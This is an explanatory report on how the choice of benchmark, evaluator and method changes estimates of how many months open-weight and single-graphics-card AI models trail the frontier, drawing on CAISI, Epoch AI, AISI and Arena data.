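# How the choice of benchmark changes estimates of how far small and open AI models lag the frontier

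## What does it mean to say a model is months behind the frontier?

AI models improve fast enough that people often measure the gap between two of them in time. A model is six months behind if it can do today what the best model could do six months ago. People usually say this about models that anyone can download, or models small enough to run on a home computer, and they usually give a single number for the lag, which depends heavily on the test used to measure it.

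For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek V4 Pro in late April 2026, free for anyone to download. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests AI models, ran its own evaluation and put V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models (CAISI, 2026). CAISI also looked at the scores DeepSeek had published, and on those V4 Pro was only about two months behind. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gave a longer lag in reasoning of "approximately 3 to 6 months".

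The two figures from CAISI come down to which older American model V4 Pro most resembles. On DeepSeek's scores it resembles GPT-5.4 from OpenAI and Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic, which had been out for about two months. On CAISI's tests, some of which developers could not see in advance, it resembles GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. (All this concerns the April version. NVIDIA (2026) lists a newer V4 Pro from August.)

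### Frontier, open, closed and small

The frontier is the best score that any publicly released model has reached on a given test by a given date. Each test has its own frontier, so one company's model can lead on science questions while another's leads on programming. On a chart, the frontier rises when a better model comes out, stays flat until the next one, and never falls. Unreleased models are excluded unless otherwise stated. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, points out that the leading closed labs do not always release their most capable models, so the frontier can understate what those labs have built.

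In practice, a language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are set during training. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model, alter it or build on it. The more common term, "open source", is often inaccurate because the developer may keep the training data and code private. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and customers send their questions to the developer's own service or to a licensed host.

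In this report, a small model is one that fits on a single consumer graphics card, the kind people buy for video games. The card's memory limits how many parameters the model can have. Epoch AI calculated this limit for Nvidia's RTX 5090, which has a little under 30 gibibytes available. After the usual compression, a model needs about 0.54 bytes per parameter, so 40 billion parameters take about 20 gibibytes. The model's working memory for a text of about 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) takes another 6.6 gibibytes, and other software takes about 2. That nearly fills the card, so the limit is about 40 billion parameters. For the previous card, the RTX 4090, Epoch AI set the limit at 28 billion.

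V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, forty times as many as the card can hold. It uses only 49 billion of them for any one token, but the card would still have to hold them all. "Small" also excludes the cheaper "mini" models that closed developers sell, whatever their size, because customers can't download them.

### Three comparisons behind one phrase

Most headlines about open models concern how far the largest open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Calling these models "open" means that people are allowed to run them, not that they can afford the data-centre hardware many of them need.

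The lag of single-card models is a separate measure, and it is the one that matters to someone who wants to run a model on their own desk. Single-card models are a subset of open-weight models, so the best of them cannot have a shorter lag than the best open-weight model of any size if both lags are measured on the same test, on the same date and by the same method. If two published figures seem to show a shorter lag for single-card models, the tests, dates or methods must differ.

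Epoch AI finds that the gap between Chinese and American models closely resembles the gap between open and closed models, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, while the American models at the frontier are closed. This overlap is recent and could end. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the research institute Ai2, wrote in early 2026 that the open models people talked about had all been Chinese for the past twelve months. Before that, he recalls in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (2026), they were almost always Meta's Llama models, which are American. Some Chinese developers also now keep models closed. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* describes the open release of V4 as going against a recent trend among Chinese labs.

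CAISI's eight-month figure is an estimate of the gap between China and the United States, since its chart plots the best model from each country. It can also be read as the gap between open and closed models, but only because V4 Pro happens to be open and the leading American models are closed.

### What a benchmark score is

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. The score is usually the percentage that the model gets right. It depends not only on the model but also on how long the evaluator lets it reason, which tools and instructions it gets, and how much computing power it may use. CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a well-known programming test, tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores, and suspects that differences like these are the reason. So if an open model's score comes from one evaluator and a closed model's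 from another, the gap between them may partly reflect how each evaluator ran the test.

One kind of benchmark is a set of mathematics or science questions with answers that are easy to check. GPQA-Diamond, for example, has difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and other sets draw on mathematics competitions. These sets are cheap to run, so scores are available for many models.

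Coding tests measure whether a model can write working software. In SWE-Bench Verified, the model tries to fix real problems reported in open-source projects, and the evaluator runs automatic checks to see whether each fix works. In PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, the model must rewrite a command-line tool in a different programming language.

SimpleQA, from OpenAI, tests factual recall with short questions that each have a single correct answer. The model normally has to answer without searching the web, so long reasoning is of limited help if it hasn't learned the fact.

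In an agentic benchmark, the model uses tools over many steps: it runs a command, reads the output, and decides what to try next. CAISI's CTF-Archive-Diamond, for example, contains 285 hard hacking challenges. Instead of a percentage score, some evaluators report a time horizon, which is how long a task takes a person when the model's success rate on tasks of that length is 50%. Agentic and coding tests overlap, and CAISI runs the coding tests SWE-Bench Verified and PortBench as agentic tests.

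Human votes can rank models without an answer key. On the Arena site (formerly LMArena), a visitor types in any request, reads replies from two anonymous models and picks the one they prefer. The site computes each model's rating from many such votes, much as chess federations rate players. The rating measures which replies people prefer, and those may not be the correct ones.

Finally, a combined index reduces many benchmark scores to one number per model. The two that matter most here are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Much of an index's appeal is that it gives a single line to draw on a chart. Lambert complains that the Artificial Analysis index squeezes "far too many error bars, stories, and weaknesses into one metric", and that an average can hide a dramatic difference on a single test.

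All of these kinds of tests except the human votes can be public or private. Developers can study the questions in a public benchmark, and those questions may end up in a model's training data, on purpose or by accident. In a private benchmark, the evaluator withholds some or all of the questions or answers.

This list is incomplete. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running collection of its findings, has separate entries on how far open models trail in general ability, cybersecurity and working out how IKEA furniture fits together.

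### Points and months

The score gap is the difference in points between two models' scores on the same date. The lag is the time between the frontier reaching a given score and the trailing model reaching it. On a chart of scores over time, the score gap is a vertical distance and the lag is a horizontal one. A score gap alone does not determine a lag, though people often treat the two as interchangeable.

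In a hypothetical case, an open model comes out in October and scores 60 on two tests. The best closed model scores 70 on both.

| | January | April | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier, test A | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| Frontier, test B | 64 | 66 | 68 | 70 |
| Open model, both tests | – | – | – | 60 |

The score gap is 10 points on both tests. On test A the frontier was at 60 in July, so the lag is three months. On test B the frontier was already past 60 in January, so the lag is more than nine months. If the frontier was climbing at the same two points a quarter before January, it reached 60 in July of the previous year, and the lag is fifteen months.

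When the frontier moves at a steady pace, the lag is the score gap divided by the frontier's speed:

lag (in months) = score gap (in points) ÷ frontier's progress (in points per month)

The same gap in scores means a longer lag on a test where frontier scores rise slowly than on one where they rise quickly. A long lag can mean that the open model is weak, or that frontier scores on that test have barely risen for a year, perhaps because the best models are already close to full marks.

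Real frontiers move in steps, so in practice analysts calculate the lag from dates. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) defines an open model's lag on the Artificial Analysis index as D − T, where D is its release date and T is the earliest date on which any closed model had scored at least as high. It warns that this is the gap at the open model's own level of ability, and that the best closed model may be much further ahead.

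Suppose the new closed model in the table scored 85 on test A in October instead of 70. The score gap would grow from 10 points to 25, but the lag would stay at three months because the frontier still reached 60 in July. Someone who follows only the lag would miss this jump, at least until the next open model came out. The three-month lag is also not a forecast that open models will reach 85 by January. That depends on how fast they are improving.

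### Who uses lag figures

Buyers are the most obvious users of lag estimates. Lambert describes the market as a balance between the value of the most intelligent model, which many people (Lambert included) still pay for, and the very large savings once an open model can do a given task. A company that wants to sort invoices can do without a frontier model, but it needs to know whether open models can sort them well enough yet and, if not, roughly how long the wait will be. A lag measured on competition mathematics is of little use for that purpose.

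Officials treat the lag as warning time. If a closed model can do something dangerous today, the lag gives a rough idea of when a model with published weights, which its developer cannot take back, might do the same. The UK's AI Security Institute tracks the lag in hacking ability for this reason and calls it a "preparation time", in which defenders with access to the best closed systems can act before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also lists the lag among its main points, as something that changes the risks.

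US policy has also relied on this kind of monitoring. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) considered whether the government should restrict open weights. Its *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advised against restriction for the time being, and recommended that the government keep collecting evidence and preserve the option to restrict some kinds of model later. This policy requires someone to keep measuring how capable open models are.

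Investors care because the lag affects how long a closed developer can charge a premium. US stock markets fell briefly after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, on fears that China was catching up. In August 2026, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues argued in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody had used R1 for economically valuable work. But they thought the newest open models could do many of the coding and agentic tasks behind Anthropic's revenue, which they put at more than $65 billion a year.

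Lag figures also appear in the debate over American export controls on advanced chips. In *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations credits the controls with helping to produce the American lead, and expects that closing their loopholes would extend it to "years, not months". A lag figure may show that a lead exists, but not how large it would have been without the controls. McGuire also lists other influences, including smuggled chips and the copying of American models' outputs.

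Michael Horowitz, also of the Council, thinks arguing about the size of the gap is a mistake because the contest over adoption matters more. In Horowitz's view, a second-best model can spread widely if it is cheap and open.

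## How is a difference in scores turned into months?

OpenAI released the reasoning model o1-preview on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek's R1, released on 20 January 2025, was the first open-weight model to match o1-preview's scores on several tests. The releases were 130 days apart, so open models were 4.3 months behind on those tests.

The threshold-crossing method measures the time between a closed model first reaching a chosen score and an open model first reaching it. Most benchmarks allow many thresholds, say one every five points, and each one that an open model reaches adds another measured lag.

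The lag can change a lot from one score level to the next. In the data that Epoch AI collected in September 2026 for its combined index, the ECI, o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini were the first closed models above 135 points, and R1 was the first open one. The lag at 135 is therefore 4.3 months again. At 139 points, the first closed model is the full version of o1, from 17 December 2024, and the first open model is still R1, so the lag is 1.1 months.

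The 4.3 months is the lag at a lower score that R1 also passed, while the 1.1 months is the lag at R1's own score when it was released. The formula D − T, which yaroslavvb applies to the Artificial Analysis index, sets the threshold at the open model's own score, so it gives the shortest of the lags that a new model closes. The results still range from 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3, which came out in December 2024.

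### Finding the neighbours

Two models rarely get exactly the same score, so usually no past frontier model matches the trailing one. An analyst can instead find the frontier models that scored just above and just below it, and count the months back to each.

scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, did this for Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026. On the ECI, K3 fell between two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3 Codex from 5 February and GPT-5.4 Pro from 5 March. Counting back to GPT-5.4 Pro gives 4.4 months. That is probably too short, because GPT-5.4 Pro is better than K3 and OpenAI presumably passed K3's level some time before finishing it. Counting back to GPT-5.3 Codex gives 5.3 months, which is too long because K3 is better than GPT-5.3 Codex.

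K3's provisional score at the time was about 155.5. Epoch AI later put it at 157.3, which is still between the scores of the same two models, so the range of 4.4 to 5.3 months did not change.

AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, also matches models that perform similarly, but on two kinds of hacking test. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February on short, narrow tasks. On longer simulated attacks it was closer to Claude Opus 4.5 from the previous November. AISI therefore reports a lag of 4 to 7 months. The lower figure comes from the short tasks and the higher one from the simulated attacks, each based on a single match, so the range is not a margin of error.

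### Measuring between trend lines

The other way to deal with uneven releases is to fit one line to the leading group's scores over time and another to the trailing group's, then measure the horizontal distance between them. scaling01 prefers this method because it doesn't favour either side and can show whether the gap is growing or shrinking.

The trend lines give a longer lag for Kimi K3's release date than the neighbouring models do. On the ECI, the lag is 6.1 months from the trend lines and 4.4 to 5.3 months from the neighbouring models. On the Artificial Analysis index, it is 2.9 months from the trend lines and 1.2 to 1.6 months from the neighbours. K3 did better than the line through earlier Chinese models would have predicted, and a single new model has little effect on a fitted line.

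The trend line should discount K3 if K3 was just an unusually good release. But if K3 marks the start of faster progress, the trend line will overstate the lag until more models come out. scaling01 leans towards the first view, arguing that AI progress has changed pace only once or twice in about five years, and that neither change had to do with model size.

The analyst also has to choose the shape of the trend line. The Artificial Analysis index runs from 0 to 100, so scaling01 fits an S-shaped curve that flattens near the top. The ECI has no maximum, so a straight line is enough.

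### When are two scores a tie?

All of these methods treat scores as exact, although they aren't. In the table Epoch AI published in May 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.1 had an ECI of 149.94 and GPT-5 had 150.00. GLM-5.1 was therefore just short of a level the frontier had reached in August 2025, which put it eight months behind at its release in April 2026.

By September, more benchmark results had come in, and Epoch AI had revised GLM-5.1's score by less than one point, to 150.85. That put it above both GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro. The first model to beat it was now Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, so the lag at release fell by more than three months, to 4.6 months.

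Epoch AI's estimate of May 2026 uses a statistical rule that makes this kind of accident less likely. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the open-weight model with the highest ECI so far and found the most recent date on which the frontier model was not significantly better than that model. Each day's lag is the time since that date, and the published figure is the average of these lags.

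Epoch AI uses a technique called the bootstrap to decide whether one model is "significantly better" than another. It draws a random sample from all its benchmark scores, in which some scores appear more than once and others drop out, recalculates every model's ECI from that sample, and repeats this many times. It always compares two models within the same sample, because a sample that happens to raise one model's score may raise the other's too. If the open model scores higher in at least 5% of the samples, Epoch AI counts it as having caught up.

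This rule is generous to open models, since one can lose in 19 samples out of 20 and still count as level with the frontier model. Uncertainty also shortens the measured lag, because the less anyone knows about an open model, the harder it is to show that an old frontier model was better. Further testing could therefore lengthen the measured lag even if the models don't change.

The average lag came to four months. Without the allowance for ties, the open model's best-estimate score has to be higher than the closed model's, and Epoch AI reports an average lag of six months.

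### Dividing points by speed

Epoch AI also found that the best open-weight model was on average 8 ECI points below the frontier over the same days, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11.

To measure the frontier's speed, Epoch AI fitted a straight line through the 13 models that set a new ECI record between September 2024 and June 2026, and found a rise of about 14 points a year. The lag is then:

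8 points ÷ 14 points per year × 12 months per year ≈ 6.9 months

The confidence interval of 7 to 11 points becomes 6 to 9.4 months. So the same index, over the same five months, can put open models four, six or nearly seven months behind. (The speed comes from a later version of the data than the gap, which makes the last figure a little rougher than the others.)

The division assumes that the frontier climbs steadily, but it hasn't. On the May scores, the frontier stayed at about 150 from August until mid-November 2025, then gained more than nine points by late April 2026. During a fast period like the second, the frontier gains a given number of points in less time than it would at its long-run average rate.

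Epoch AI describes 8 points as similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. That comparison would give an even longer lag. But GPT-5.5 was not the first model at its level, since GPT-5.4 Pro had scored within half a point of it seven weeks earlier.

The frontier's speed also depends on the period. Epoch AI found that models without reasoning training gained only 6 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. At that pace, a gap of 8 points would be a lag of 16 months. If an open developer had stayed 8 points behind throughout, its lag in months would still have more than halved because the frontier sped up.

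### Looking back and looking ahead

R1 matched o1-preview after 4.3 months. That lag can reasonably be assigned to September 2024, when o1-preview was released, or to January 2025, when R1 was released, depending on the question being asked.

A backward-looking lag is how long ago the frontier was at the trailing model's level. R1's lag of 4.3 months is as of January 2025, and anyone could calculate it the day R1 came out. Nearly all published lags are of this kind. For instance, Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored at the level the closed frontier had reached in hacking 6 to 7 months earlier.

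A forward-looking lag is the time trailing models will need to reach the frontier's current level. From September 2024 until R1 arrived, people could only guess how long trailing models would need to match o1-preview.

Forward-looking and backward-looking lags can differ widely. For a forward-looking lag, scaling01 chose Claude Mythos Preview, a harder target than K3's neighbours. Anthropic launched it on 7 April 2026 under its Glasswing project, not as an ordinary product, and it would not count under the definition of the frontier used here. scaling01 estimated its ECI at 161, based on Anthropic's own version of the index. The trend line for Chinese models reaches 161 on 7 March 2027, eleven months after the launch, with a 90% range of about 9 to 14 months. K3's backward-looking lag was less than half of that.

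Speed explains much of the difference. A backward-looking lag depends on how fast the frontier moved in the past, while a forward-looking one depends on how fast the trailing developers will move:

forward-looking lag = score gap at the frontier model's release ÷ trailing models' progress

By scaling01's estimates, Anthropic was gaining 25 ECI points a year, or 18 without Mythos Preview, compared with about 16 for Z.ai and 14 for Moonshot. A slower trailing group needs longer than the leader did to gain the same number of points. Fitting a separate line to each company also changes the forecast. Moonshot's and Z.ai's lines would each reach an ECI score of 161 in late December 2026, a little under nine months after the launch.

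This matters for anyone who uses the lag as warning time, such as a security agency that wants to know when criminals will be able to download a model that hacks as well as today's best. AISI's estimate of 4 to 7 months measures how long open developers took to close the last gap. It is a fair guide to the future only if they take about as long to close the next one.

### Gaps that are still open

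Some lags have only a lower bound. When Epoch AI collected its data on 1 September 2026, no open-weight model had reached the 158.6 points that GPT-5.4 Pro scored in March. The lag at that level was therefore at least 5.9 months.

The other kind of lower bound occurs when a lag has ended but began before the record did. On test B in the earlier table, for example, the frontier had passed the open model's score before the first test, so nobody knows when the lag started.

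Gaps that are still open don't give a definite number of months, but leaving them out makes the average too short because they include the slowest to close. A medical researcher would make the same mistake by estimating survival time only from patients who had died.

This affects the estimate that Epoch AI published in October 2025. Epoch averaged the horizontal distance between the open and closed frontiers only at ECI values that both had reached. The best open model with a score was the May 2025 version of R1, at just under 140 points, while GPT-5 was at about 150. The average lag therefore excluded about ten points of frontier progress.

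Missing scores also caused an error in the opposite direction. Epoch AI warned that the current gap probably looked larger than it was, because Epoch had too few results for newer open models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. In the September 2026 data, gpt-oss-120b is slightly below that version of R1, but a Qwen3 reasoning model that Alibaba released in July 2025 is almost three points above it.

The day-by-day rule of May 2026 has no unfinished gaps to leave out, because on any given day there is a best open model and an earlier date to compare it with. But the lag it gives goes up and down depending on when models are released.

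### Release dates, luck and full marks

The table shows D − T, calculated from Epoch AI's September 2026 scores. Each lag is measured from the first closed model that scored at least as high as the open one.

| Open-weight model | Released | ECI | First closed model at that level | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 124.6 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 13.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 129.0 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 1.1 |
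| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | o1, December 2024 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | o3, April 2025 | 7.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 152.0 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 6.9 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 4.4 |

The lag fell by more than a year in the eleven weeks between DeepSeek-V2 and Llama 3.1 405B, though open models improved by only 4.4 points. The frontier had gained less than three points in the fourteen months after GPT-4, so a small gain in score removed many months of lag.

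Between open releases, the lag grows by one day every day. On 15 July 2026, GLM-5.2 was the best open-weight model on the index, and the frontier had passed its score 7.9 months earlier. Kimi K3 came out the next day, and the lag dropped to 4.4 months. Two analysts who published on those two days could have reported lags 3.5 months apart using the same data and formula.

Luck also affects when a model first crosses a threshold. On GPQA-Diamond, the test of difficult science questions, Epoch AI recorded 48% for Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, 56% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June and 51% for Llama 3.1 405B in July. Among these three models, the lag at a 50% threshold is 1.1 months, measured from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Llama. But Claude 3 Opus's score had a standard error of 3 points. If it had scored two points higher by chance, the lag would have been measured from March and would have been 4.6 months.

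These errors do not always cancel out. The first model to cross a threshold is more likely than the others to have scored high by luck, and a group with more models in the test has more chances of an early lucky score. Many evaluators test more closed models than open ones, which tends to make the closed models' crossing date too early and the estimated lag too long.

A test that has become too easy causes a different problem. RedMonk (2026), a software industry analyst firm, gives the example of GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Models had effectively solved it within 16 months of GPT-3.5's result in December 2022. By late 2024, an open DeepSeek model and Claude Sonnet both scored about 96%.

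Once a test is saturated like this, a lag measured on it means very little. An open model that scores 96% may have no lag, while one that scores 95%, perhaps because of one badly worded question, has a lag equal to the time since a closed model first scored 95%, which could be years. The formula divides the score gap by the frontier's speed, and when both are close to zero, the result can be almost anything. RedMonk keeps saturated tests in its analysis only as a record of how open models caught up in the past.

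Analysts who want to follow the lag over several years therefore have to keep changing tests. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history into eras, starting with 2022 to 2024 and Meta's Llama 2, and judge the models in each era by the benchmarks that mattered then. This avoids saturated tests, but a change in the lag between eras may be partly due to the change of tests. A combined index such as the ECI is meant to solve this by putting old and new tests on one scale.

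### Can 5 to 22 months and 3 months both be right?

In 2024 Epoch AI published a report on how far open models trailed closed ones, measured one benchmark at a time. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on policy for open-weight models, gives the report's range as about 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Epoch AI's later summary gives a range from 6 months on GPQA-Diamond to 20 months on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Ben Cottier, who led the work, told TIME that the lag was about one year.

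A year later, Epoch AI put the average lag on the ECI at 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The estimate covered January 2023 to October 2025, so it included much of the same period as the 2024 report.

Averaging many tests into one number hides the extremes, but that explains only part of the difference, because three months is shorter than any lag in the earlier range.

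Llama 3.1 405B can be used to support both conclusions. It was the first open model to match the original GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, and TIME correctly reported that this took about 16 months. But Epoch AI rated it on par with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model and about a month old. The gap had closed, and it stayed closed until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024. The 16 months is the time open models took to reach GPT-4's level, not how far they trailed the best closed model once they reached it.

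The October 2025 estimate also counted near-ties as catching up. It treated DeepSeek-V2 as having matched GPT-4 after about 14 months, although DeepSeek-V2 scored 125 and GPT-4 scored 126. In the May 2026 estimate, counting near-ties reduced the average lag from six months to four.

The later estimate also covered another year of models. In early 2025 Epoch AI noted how quickly the gap had narrowed on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems. The best downloadable model had been Microsoft's Phi-4, which was 29 percentage points behind o1. R1 was 2 points behind the leading closed model, o3-mini.

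The increase from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026 is weak evidence that open models fell further behind. Epoch AI calls the new gap "slightly larger", but the October figure is an average over score levels across almost three years, and the May figure is an average over the days in a five-month period. Four months is also well inside the October estimate's confidence interval.

The ECI gives a longer average lag for the similar comparison between Chinese and American models. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four. The gap between open and closed models disappeared in the summer of 2024, but that does not shorten this average because Llama is American.

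## How far behind are single-graphics-card models, and why is the lag longest on human votes?

Most of the lags so far are for open-weight models that need a data centre. Models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card usually trail by more. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best models that could run on a card costing under $2,500 matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. The low end comes from exam-style tests and a combined index, and the high end from human votes on Arena.

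### What fits on the card

The size limit for models on a single card rose from 28 billion to 40 billion parameters when the RTX 5090 arrived in January 2025, so some of the progress in single-card models comes from better hardware. Epoch AI also attributes the progress to open developers scaling up their models about as fast as closed ones, and to the success of distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger model's outputs.

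Both limits assume a text of about 8,000 tokens. Reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, can average 20,000 tokens per reply. Epoch AI estimates that a reply of that length needs 15 gibibytes of working memory. An RTX 5090 would then have room for roughly 25 billion parameters, too few for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning models in the study. Some techniques shrink the working memory, so an owner who uses them may still be able to run these models.

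Gemma 4 31B, a Google model from April 2026, needs an 80-gigabyte data-centre card at full precision. HotHardware's *Google's Gemma 4 Open Models Target On-Device AI From Phones To GPUs* says that people with 24- or 32-gigabyte gaming cards have to use compressed versions, which lose some performance. Epoch AI's method doesn't account for that loss, so the true lag on a home computer is probably a little longer than the published one. Models can also run slowly even when they fit in memory. Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond* found severe bottlenecks in the software that runs them.

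### Exams say seven months, voters say twelve

Epoch AI used four measures. GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, are sets of exam questions. The other two are the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and the Arena rating.

Scores for small models were harder to find because Epoch AI's own database concentrates on models near the frontier. Epoch AI picked its candidates from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, which stopped in February 2025, and from Artificial Analysis. For the two exams, it used Artificial Analysis' score for each model if there was one, then its own, and the developer's only if neither existed, since developers' figures tend to be slightly higher. The frontier models' GPQA-Diamond scores all came from Epoch AI's database, so on that benchmark the small models were mostly tested by a different organization from the frontier models.

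Epoch AI then measured the average distance between straight trend lines for the two groups. The lag was 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis index, 7.3 on MMLU-Pro, 7.4 on GPQA-Diamond and 12.4 on Arena. Using S-shaped curves instead gave nearly the same results.

The index at that time included both exams, so the three shorter lags don't independently confirm one another. A fairer summary is that exam-style tests gave a lag of about seven months and human votes gave about twelve.

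Epoch AI also warns that small open models are more likely than others to be tuned for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. This could explain part of the longer lag on Arena, because tuning a model for multiple-choice science questions helps less when users can ask it anything.

### Two models released six days apart

The averages hide large differences between models. Alibaba released QwQ-32B on 6 March 2025, and Google released Gemma 3 27B on 12 March. Both fit on an RTX 5090. The table applies the threshold-crossing rule to Epoch AI's scores and dates, with the first frontier model at each level in brackets. (The lags are not Epoch AI's own figures, only arithmetic on its table. That table dates o1 to 5 December 2024, twelve days earlier than the ECI data do.)

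| Measure | QwQ-32B score | QwQ-32B lag in months | Gemma 3 27B score | Gemma 3 27B lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 48 | 3.0 (o1) | 25 | 10.0 (GPT-4o) |
| MMLU-Pro | 76% | 4.4 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024) | 67% | 12.4 (Claude 3 Opus) |
| GPQA-Diamond | 59% | 5.8 (o1-mini) | 43% | 12.4 (Claude 3 Opus) |
| Arena rating | 1,336 | 9.8 (GPT-4o) | 1,363 | 4.6 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024) |

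QwQ-32B is seven months closer to the frontier than Gemma 3 on the index, but five months further from it on Arena. So the choice of measure changes which model is ahead, as well as how far behind they both are.

This is probably because QwQ-32B is a reasoning model and Gemma 3 is not. Reasoning at length helps a great deal with a hard physics question that has one right answer, but much less with writing a birthday speech. Arena's visitors make many different kinds of requests.

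The lag for single-card models as a group is based on the best such model on each measure. In March 2025 that would mean QwQ-32B's 3.0 months on the index and Gemma 3's 4.6 months on Arena. Both figures are correct, but no one model achieved both. Someone who downloaded QwQ-32B for its index score got a model that was almost ten months behind on Arena's human votes.

Small changes in score matter here as well. Gemma 3 scored 25 on the index, just ahead of Claude 3 Opus at 24. If Gemma 3 had scored one point lower, its lag would have been 12.4 months on the index too.

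### How votes become a rating

Arena's founders, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, described their method in *Chatbot Arena* (2024), named after the site as it then was. They used the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for ranking competitors from the results of pairwise contests. It gives each model one rating, R, and assumes that the chance of model A beating model B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

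chance that A wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) ÷ 400))

A computer then searches for the set of ratings that makes the recorded votes most likely. Leaving ties aside, two models with equal ratings should each win half of their contests, and a model rated 100 points above another should win 64%. Only the differences between ratings are meaningful, so a rating of 1,363 means nothing on its own.

By this formula, Gemma 3's 27-point lead over QwQ-32B means voters would choose it 54 times out of 100. That slight preference is the difference between a lag of 4.6 months and one of 9.8 months.

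Arena scores at the frontier also rise slowly. Epoch AI found that the best models gained about 80 points a year, so a new frontier model would beat one from a year earlier in only 61% of contests. At that rate, the average single-card lag of 12.4 months equals about 83 points, and single-card models would still have won almost four in ten contests against the frontier.

Easy requests, which both models in a comparison answer well, push human votes towards an even split. This shrinks both the measured gap between small models and the frontier and the frontier's measured yearly progress. Since the lag is the gap divided by the yearly progress, easy requests lengthen it only if they shrink the progress by a larger proportion than the gap.

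### Can a model win votes without being better?

Voters may prefer a long answer with headings, bullet points and bold text to a short one that is equally correct, because it can seem more thorough. In August 2024 Arena introduced style control to deal with this. The formula above then also includes the differences between the two replies in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold passages. Arena estimates how much each difference sways voters at the same time as it estimates the ratings, so a model should no longer gain from formatting alone.

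The correction changed the order of the models. Arena reported that GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. It also reported that response length mattered more than any other feature of style.

Epoch AI used the style-controlled ratings, so a preference for long, well-formatted replies is unlikely to explain the 12.4-month lag. But style control corrects only for the features Arena measures, which don't include charm or flattery. It may also remove some credit that better models deserve, if they tend to write longer answers because they have more to say.

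Voters can also be wrong, since few of them check facts. Chiang and colleagues tested this by asking experts to judge a sample of the same contests. The experts agreed with the ordinary voters 72% to 83% of the time and with each other 79% to 90% of the time, so the voters did only slightly worse than an expert.

A different complaint concerns which models get onto the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues, in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), found that Arena let some large companies test many private versions of a model and publish the rating of only the best. Meta had tested 27 versions in the run-up to Llama 4. Even if 27 versions are equally good, one of them will get lucky. If each rating has a standard error of 10 points, the highest of the 27 will on average be about 20 points too high, which is worth three months of frontier progress. (The standard error is an assumption, chosen to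 keep the sum simple.)

Arena replied that its policy on testing before release was public and open to every developer, and that a company that submits fewer models has not been treated unfairly. The statistical problem remains, because developers with the most models to test benefit most from the policy. However, if Arena keeps collecting votes for a model after its release, the new votes should gradually reduce the effect of early luck on its score.

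In April 2025, Meta submitted an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, to Arena's leaderboard, where it came second. The downloadable version was a different model, and it later ranked about thirtieth. Arena said that Meta had not interpreted Arena's policy as expected. Arena also published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head contests and changed its rules.

These problems can bias estimates of the lag in either direction. Closed developers have more money and more private versions to test, which can make open models look worse than they are. But Llama 4 is an open-weight model, and an estimate of its lag from that first leaderboard would have been far too short.

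### Why did voters put small models further back?

Much of the answer is that the 12.4 months is an average over a period in which the lag was shrinking. Epoch AI found that single-card models gained about 125 Arena points a year, compared with the frontier's 80. Dividing the yearly change in the gap by the frontier's speed gives the yearly change in the lag:

(80 − 125) ÷ 80 × 12 months ≈ −6.8 months

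If the average lag of 12.4 months applies to the middle of a two-year period, the lag fell from about 19 months at the start to between five and six at the end. These trends cannot continue for long, because the lines would meet in 2026, and voters would then rate a model that runs on a gaming card as highly as the best model in the world.

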